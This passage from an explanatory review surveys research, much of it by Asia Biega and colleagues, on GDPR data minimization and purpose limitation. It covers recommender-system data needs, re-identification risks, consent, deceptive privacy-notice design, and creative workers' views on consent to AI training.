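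They also tried to fit a separate curve for each user, which per-user minimization would require, but this worked poorly. For about 20% of users, more data made the recommendations worse, while FIDO fits curves in which more data always help. Each user also had few ratings for testing, so part of that 20% may be noise.

### Less data and privacy

A smaller dataset does not necessarily protect the people in it. In *The Data Minimization Principle in Machine Learning*, Ganesh, Shokri and colleagues (2024) removed individual entries from several datasets and then attacked what was left. They could delete more than 80% of the entries in the records of 11,162 bank customers and lose only 2% in accuracy. But after most of the minimization algorithms had deleted about 80% of the data from images of handwritten digits, an attacker could still match almost every image to its original, because the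 few remaining pixels were enough to tell the images apart.

This test was demanding because the attacker already had the complete originals. But the researchers also showed that an attacker could fill in many deleted values from general statistics, because the values in a record tend to depend on each other. They propose counting privacy as a goal when choosing what to delete. On the digits, a simple rule that favoured deleting the most distinctive features cut the risk of re-identification by more than half for the same loss of accuracy. *Only Whats Necessary* (2026) applies a similar idea to video surveillance. It scores each level of minimization on how well a system detects unusual events and how much private information another model can infer.

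Biega and colleagues anticipated the objection in 2020. They understood data protection broadly, as "the fair and proper use of information about people", in the British regulator's words, and did not offer minimization as a definition of privacy. On this view, a company should not hold data it has no use for, even if deleting the data would not make anyone harder to identify.

Their figures show that minimization made people only slightly harder to identify, but limited what an attacker could then learn about them. When profiles held seven random ratings, an attacker had to know an average of 1.89 films, if they were the right ones, to single out one person among all the users. When profiles held up to 100 ratings, the average was 1.55. After identifying someone, the attacker could learn about five other ratings from the smaller profile, compared with several dozen from the larger one.

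### How much data is necessary?

Later research has made a general answer look less likely. Leysen, Favier and Goethals (2025), in *What Data is Really Necessary?*, dropped the requirement that everyone supply the same amount. For each user, they looked for the smallest part of the history that would preserve a set share of that user's recommendation quality. One of their methods starts with the full history, repeatedly deletes the item whose removal reduces quality least, and stops when any further deletion would push quality below the target. The table shows the share of the data that remained under the best method in each case.

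| Model and quality target | Netflix | MovieLens | Million Song Dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASE, 98% | 49.3% | 60.8% | 67.3% |
| ItemKNN, 98% | 27.0% | 15.5% | 49.1% |
| EASE, 100% | 98.5% | 98.7% | 97.8% |
| ItemKNN, 100% | 92.5% | 99.9% | 88.2% |

Leysen and colleagues found that EASE, the more accurate of the two models, needed almost all of the Netflix data to keep 100% of its recommendation quality. When they lowered the target to 98%, about half of the data became unnecessary. The less accurate ItemKNN needed much less data at the 98% target, so how much data is necessary also depends on which model a company is entitled to use. Users with long histories could usually lose a larger share of their data, but that share still varied widely among users with equally long histories.

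Even with a fixed model and target, there may be no single necessary set of data. When Ganesh and colleagues ran the same algorithm five times on the bank records and kept a quarter of the entries each time, no two of the retained sets had more than about 26% in common.

The 2025 method cannot reduce collection, because it needs the full history to decide what to delete. It also takes a lot of computation. For EASE on Netflix, the deletion method ran the model more than 6,000 times per user on average. Like the 2020 experiment, the study is limited because its models had learned from other people's complete histories. Since a single user provides too few test items, the researchers judged quality mainly by whether the list from the reduced history resembled the one from the full history. On separate test data, average quality was close to the 98% target.

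Studies of recommenders built on language models have produced conflicting results. In *Less is More* (2026), Chauhan and Venkateswarlu asked four models to predict the next office product that each of 50 people would buy. The models did no better with 50 past purchases than with five. But the test was small and the models were already dated. The average score also stayed around 0.2 out of 1, so the task may have been too hard for extra history to make a visible difference. *Reasoning to Rank* (2026) reports that a model trained specifically for recommendation made good use of additional history in a test with up to 20 past interactions.

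*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data for Recommender Systems* (Abdou, 2026) provides the strongest recent evidence against stopping data collection early. Abdou trained ten combinations of software and algorithm on 11 datasets with up to 100 million interactions. Ranking quality usually kept rising, and in about three quarters of the cases it was highest with the most data. Rising quality alone would not contradict FIDO, which stops while quality is still improving. But in the median case, the last part of the data improved quality about as much per interaction as the average over the whole range, so the gains had not yet slowed. A rule like FIDO's might then allow a service to collect everything. Abdou measured total training data, not the amount per person, and drew the test data from the same samples, so the test changed along with the amount of data.

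Companies' practices differ too. At ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, one user's history can contain tens of thousands of records, according to *USDB* (2026), a description of the company's storage system. *Generative Search and Recommendation at Shopify* (2026) describes a recommender that ignores clicks more than 30 days old because they no longer reflect what the buyer wants, but uses purchases of any age. Clicks left out of a model's input may still be stored, and the GDPR's minimization rule also applies to stored data.

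## Accountability in law and in practice

A company that could manage with less data has little reason to delete any unless the law requires it. When Biega and Finck published their legal analysis in 2021, several commentators thought the law should stop requiring companies to delete data. Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Yann Padova had argued that big data could reach its potential only if companies reused data for different purposes "over and over again". Lokke Moerel and Corien Prins had concluded that purpose limitation "will have to be abandoned".

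Biega and Finck answered with computing research showing that extra data improve results less and less in several fields, including personalized search and image recognition. Engineers also discard data to get better models, for example by removing outliers or features that add nothing. Abdou's 2026 tests, in which recommendations usually kept improving up to the largest dataset, weaken the first point for recommender systems. Biega and Finck also made the legal argument that the two principles do not become obsolete just because following them has drawbacks. The principles exist to reduce the risks that stored data will leak or reveal things people never disclosed.

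Biega and Finck are more sceptical about what purpose limitation achieves. Almost any lawful purpose can pass the specification test if a controller's lawyers word it precisely enough. The controller can also list purposes it does not have yet, to cover future uses. The ban on incompatible reuse restricts companies more, and Biega and Finck suggest a way to compute compatibility. Suppose an outdoor shop collects ratings to recommend hiking gear, then starts selling hiking clothes. If tastes in gear and clothes are correlated, the same data will probably improve both kinds of recommendation, so the shop could argue that the new use is compatible. Biega and Finck warn about spurious correlations. Genuine correlations could also be a problem, because many tastes are related and a test based on correlation alone would allow a great deal of reuse.

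The GDPR also permits reuse of personal data for statistics if the results are aggregate and are not used for decisions about individuals. Training a general ranking model might qualify, but using it to personalize one person's results would not. Matrix factorization does not separate these two steps, because it learns each user's taste from the same ratings that train the model.

### Four obstacles

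Biega and Finck name four practical difficulties besides the amount of data, which they do not consider the main one. The principles are hard to measure, they can conflict with fairness and accuracy, removing someone's data from a trained model takes a lot of resources, and authorities do too little to enforce the rules.

The British and Norwegian regulators had suggested measurement techniques such as learning curves, but without the detail an engineer would need. Biega and Finck want more specific guidance from the European Data Protection Board, and technical proposals that lawyers can evaluate. Yet they are unsure whether anyone should automate legal compliance at all. They point to discrimination law, where other researchers had found that the rules depend too heavily on context, intuition and judicial interpretation for a program to apply them. Software toolkits for fairness therefore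 probably fail to capture what the law requires, and a program that certified a dataset as minimal could fail in the same way. Biega and Finck leave the question open, and their research agenda still includes machine learning models that could automate compliance.

Minimization conflicts with fairness partly because deleting data can hide unfair treatment. A job site that has deleted its records of users' gender cannot easily check whether it shows women fewer well-paid jobs. Minimization can also reduce accuracy more for some people than for others, as the 2020 experiment found. The GDPR also requires data to be accurate, and a profile goes out of date if a service stops collecting data while the person's tastes change. Article 5 does not rank these principles. Biega and Finck would settle conflicts case by case, since data needed for fairness may count as adequate and necessary. A service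 could keep profiles accurate by collecting new data and deleting old data. In 2019, Google introduced automatic deletion of search and location data after 3 to 18 months, and in 2020 it made this the default for new users.

A company could abuse this flexibility by citing fairness as its reason for collecting data on gender, then using the data for something else. Purpose limitation forbids that, but few outsiders could detect it.

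The third obstacle appears when a user withdraws consent. The company must stop processing that user's data, but if the data helped to train a model, each new prediction arguably still processes them. In 2021, complete removal often meant retraining the model from scratch on everyone else's data. That takes money and energy, and the company might have to do it again when the next user withdraws. The same problem arises when a company has achieved its purpose and no longer needs the data.

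Weak enforcement makes these problems worse. Because compliance is costly and penalties are unlikely, Biega and Finck expect companies to weigh the two and often leave their practices unchanged. They describe data protection authorities as short of resources. They also describe the work as unevenly divided, because the authority responsible for a company depends on where in the EU the company is based.

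### Why an outsider can hardly check

If necessity depends on how well a system performs, a controller can influence how much data it may collect by choosing the system. Biega and Finck warn that it could pick an algorithm that performs poorly with little data. If the rule allowed RMSE to rise by at most 0.05, matrix factorization would need three random ratings per user and nearest neighbours would need 15, based on the amounts tested in the 2020 experiment. A company that chose nearest neighbours could therefore collect five times as many ratings, even though its predictions would still be worse, with an error of 0.963 against 0.861.

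Better technology can also increase the amount of data a company may legally collect. Models with many parameters need a lot of data, so firms that can afford to run them might be entitled to collect more. But a firm with its own researchers might build a custom model that needs less. Biega and Finck raise both possibilities without predicting which would prevail.

A regulator who accepted the choice of algorithm would still struggle to tell whether the remaining data were the minimum. A company can hold far too much data and still pass the obvious test, which is to delete each item in turn and see whether the results get worse. For example, a budgeting service that needs to know what a customer spent last year might collect 12 monthly totals. If any month is missing, the answer is wrong, so every item looks necessary, although a single annual figure would have been enough.

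To be certain, the regulator would have to try every selection. A history of 70 ratings has 2<sup>70</sup> subsets, more than a billion trillion. The step-by-step deletion method that Leysen and colleagues used tries only a small fraction of them, so it may not find the smallest set. Biega and Finck conclude that it may be impossible to determine whether retained data are the minimum. They add that researchers have not yet established what evidence a controller should produce.

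### Why consent does not solve the problem

The GDPR allows personal data to be used for a new purpose that is incompatible with the original one if the person consents. This consent is valid only if people understand what they are agreeing to and are free to refuse. Biega and Finck argue that online services rarely meet these conditions.

Biega and Finck cite British research from 2019 in which 63% of people accepted that advertising funds online services, but only 36% did after learning that personalized ads use personal data beyond their browsing history. Some systems are too complex to explain. In real-time bidding, advertisers compete in an automated auction for the space on a page, and visitors lack basic information about the companies that handle their data. They say a leading trade body for online advertising itself recognized that valid consent was impossible in real-time bidding.

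Users cannot freely refuse personalization if the service works only for people who agree to it. Biega and Finck therefore think consent to personalization is presumably invalid unless the service also offers a version without it. Each user decides individually whether to consent, but the decision also affects other people, because each user's data help train the recommendations that others receive.

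### Deceptive design around legitimate interest

People have a right to object when a company relies on legitimate interest instead of consent. *Investigating Deceptive Design in GDPR's Legitimate Interest* (Kyi, Shivakumar and colleagues, 2023), which Biega co-wrote, examined how websites present that right. In May 2022 a crawler visited 10,000 popular websites from a French internet address and searched the first two layers of each privacy notice for the phrase "legitimate interest". Two researchers then classified the 474 usable English notices that contained it.

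Users could object within the notice on 97.9% of these sites, but it often took some effort. Many notices had no button for objecting to everything, so users had to switch off purposes or advertising companies one at a time. On 42% of the sites, legitimate interest appeared only after a click. Each purpose is allowed only one legal basis, but on 31% of the sites a single purpose had separate switches for consent and legitimate interest, so users could switch off consent and overlook legitimate interest.

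All 474 sites used the Transparency and Consent Framework, a template from the advertising association IAB Europe. Belgium's data protection authority had found three months earlier that the framework breached the GDPR. Because so many sites use the template, a regulator could improve many notices at once by getting it changed.

Kyi and colleagues suspect that the confusing designs are intentional, partly because only 4.74% of the 10,000 sites mentioned legitimate interest, but a crawl cannot show what designers intended. The figure is also probably too low, because the crawler used a French address but searched for English words, and the researchers excluded notices in other languages.

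The researchers then asked 399 people living in the EU how comfortable they would be if a website used their data for each of eight purposes without permission.

| Purpose | Average comfort out of 5 |
|---|---|
| Security and debugging | 3.17 |
| Fraud detection and law enforcement | 3.03 |
| Developing and improving products | 2.85 |
| Archiving for research or statistics | 2.80 |
| Future innovations | 2.47 |
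| Analytics | 2.42 |
| Personalized content | 2.07 |
| Personalized advertising | 1.80 |

Respondents were more accepting of a purpose if they thought it benefited them or other users, and less accepting if they thought it benefited outside companies such as advertisers. The wording may have lowered the scores, because "without permission" is accurate but leaves out the right to object and the company's duty to weigh people's interests against its own. The sample may have raised them, because 76% of respondents were between 18 and 34, and younger people were slightly more comfortable with six of the eight purposes.

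Another question tested whether respondents understood the double switches. With consent off and legitimate interest on, 280 of the 399 respondents realized that the site would collect their data. The other 30% might well have left such a notice believing they had refused.

The crawl is now more than four years old, and notices may have changed since. Regulators could repeat it with automated tools. *What I'm Interested in is Something that Violates the Law* (2026) is an interview study with regulatory practitioners about such tools. As the quotation in its title suggests, a regulator who detects a confusing design, such as a hidden button, still has to show that it broke a rule.

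These designs could matter more if the proposed GDPR amendments expressly let AI developers rely on legitimate interest. People who did not want their data used this way would have to object, which would work only if they could find the right setting.

### What users understand and want

Even a well-designed notice is of little use if people misunderstand the purposes it lists. For *It doesn't tell me anything about how my data is used* (2024), Kyi, Mhaidli, Biega and colleagues interviewed 23 people in the UK and Ireland in June 2023 about six common purposes. Participants first saw only the names, then several descriptions of each from regulators, legislation and companies that supply privacy notices.

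None of the participants felt well informed about what happens to their data online. They all understood "personalized advertising", but they thought plain "advertising", which refers to generic ads, meant the same thing. Many suspected that every purpose was secretly about advertising. One participant responded to "strictly necessary" by asking, "Necessary for who?" People also wanted to know how long companies keep data and how to get it deleted, but the descriptions mostly did not explain this.

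Some of the participants' preferences are a poor guide to better notices. They liked reassurance, such as a statement that their data would stay anonymous, and wanted links to technical explanations they said they would probably not read. A company could satisfy both wishes without making anyone better informed. Almost all participants dismissed notices as quickly as they could, so clearer wording would mainly help the few who read them.

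Even with better descriptions, the company still decides how much data to collect. In a project with Biega, described in the slides *Rethinking Data Minimization from a User-Centered Approach*, Wang, Sharma and colleagues asked search engine users how that decision should work. Participants weighed the amount of data against the improvement in their results, much as a company would with a performance curve. But they were more willing to share data to help people with similar interests than to improve their own results. A rule based only on how a person's data benefit that person would not account for this motive.

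The project produced design ideas that would let users choose which types of data to share and how much, mark a search as sensitive, indicate that they were searching for someone else, and see which data a purpose requires. Biega and Finck had noted that purposes also vary between users. One person rates films to get recommendations and another to keep a record of what they have seen, so deleting old ratings would harm the second person even if the recommendations stayed the same.

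Wang and colleagues had not yet established whether the designs were practical, and the slides do not give the number of participants. More settings would also mean more decisions for people who already dismiss notices.

### Consent in creative work

Biega's group found similar limits to consent when it studied generative AI. For *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work*, the researchers interviewed 20 people (seven artists or designers, six writers and seven programmers) about consent, credit and compensation, which campaigners often demand together for people whose work trains AI models.

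All 20 participants wanted compensation, although many employees thought their salary was enough while they stayed with the company. Some participants wanted credit, but others did not want to share responsibility for whatever a model might produce. A product designer worried about far-right groups making images with a model trained on his work.

Almost everyone wanted companies to ask for consent, but employees doubted that they could refuse. "We can't really tell them they can't use our code for training," said one software engineer. Another was fairly comfortable with such training because the tools were not yet powerful enough to threaten his job prospects. Coding tools have improved a great deal since then, so he might answer differently now.

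The researchers recommend that companies ask workers for consent again as the technology advances and do not penalize those who refuse. They also suggest collective consent through bodies such as works councils, which could help employees who feel unable to refuse on their own. However, they do not think a company should have to remove someone's work from models it has already trained if that person later refuses. This avoids the cost of retraining, but the model that threatens a worker's job may already contain their work. This position is also hard to reconcile with the 2021 paper, which held that a company might have to stop using a model if it contained the data of someone who had withdrawn consent.

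### Public statements on governance

Biega has made some of the same criticisms outside her papers. According to the abstract of her talk in Max Planck Law's *Data Protection in Data-Driven Systems*, AI systems collect extensive personal data "despite the increasing societal costs", and the way they implement data protection principles leaves "much to be desired", for both computational and human reasons. In the PhDnet podcast episode *Data Minimization, Privacy, and Responsible Computing*, she discussed why we collect much more data than we need and why responsible computing requires several disciplines, according to the programme's summary.

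She was more optimistic about companies' motives when she spoke to a business publication for Schenker's *Interview Of The Week*. She said that consumers were becoming more aware of privacy and ethics, and told companies, "It is in your company's interest to do a better job protecting them." According to the 2021 paper, however, companies can be expected to profit from unrestricted data use while enforcement is weak. Both claims could be true if customers left companies that misused their data, but customers would first have to find out about the misuse, and most people in her group's interviews did not know what companies collected or why.

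At FAT* 2020, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing, Biega took part in a session on when not to build a system. Data minimization cannot be the basis for that decision, because it only limits the data used for a purpose that has already been chosen.
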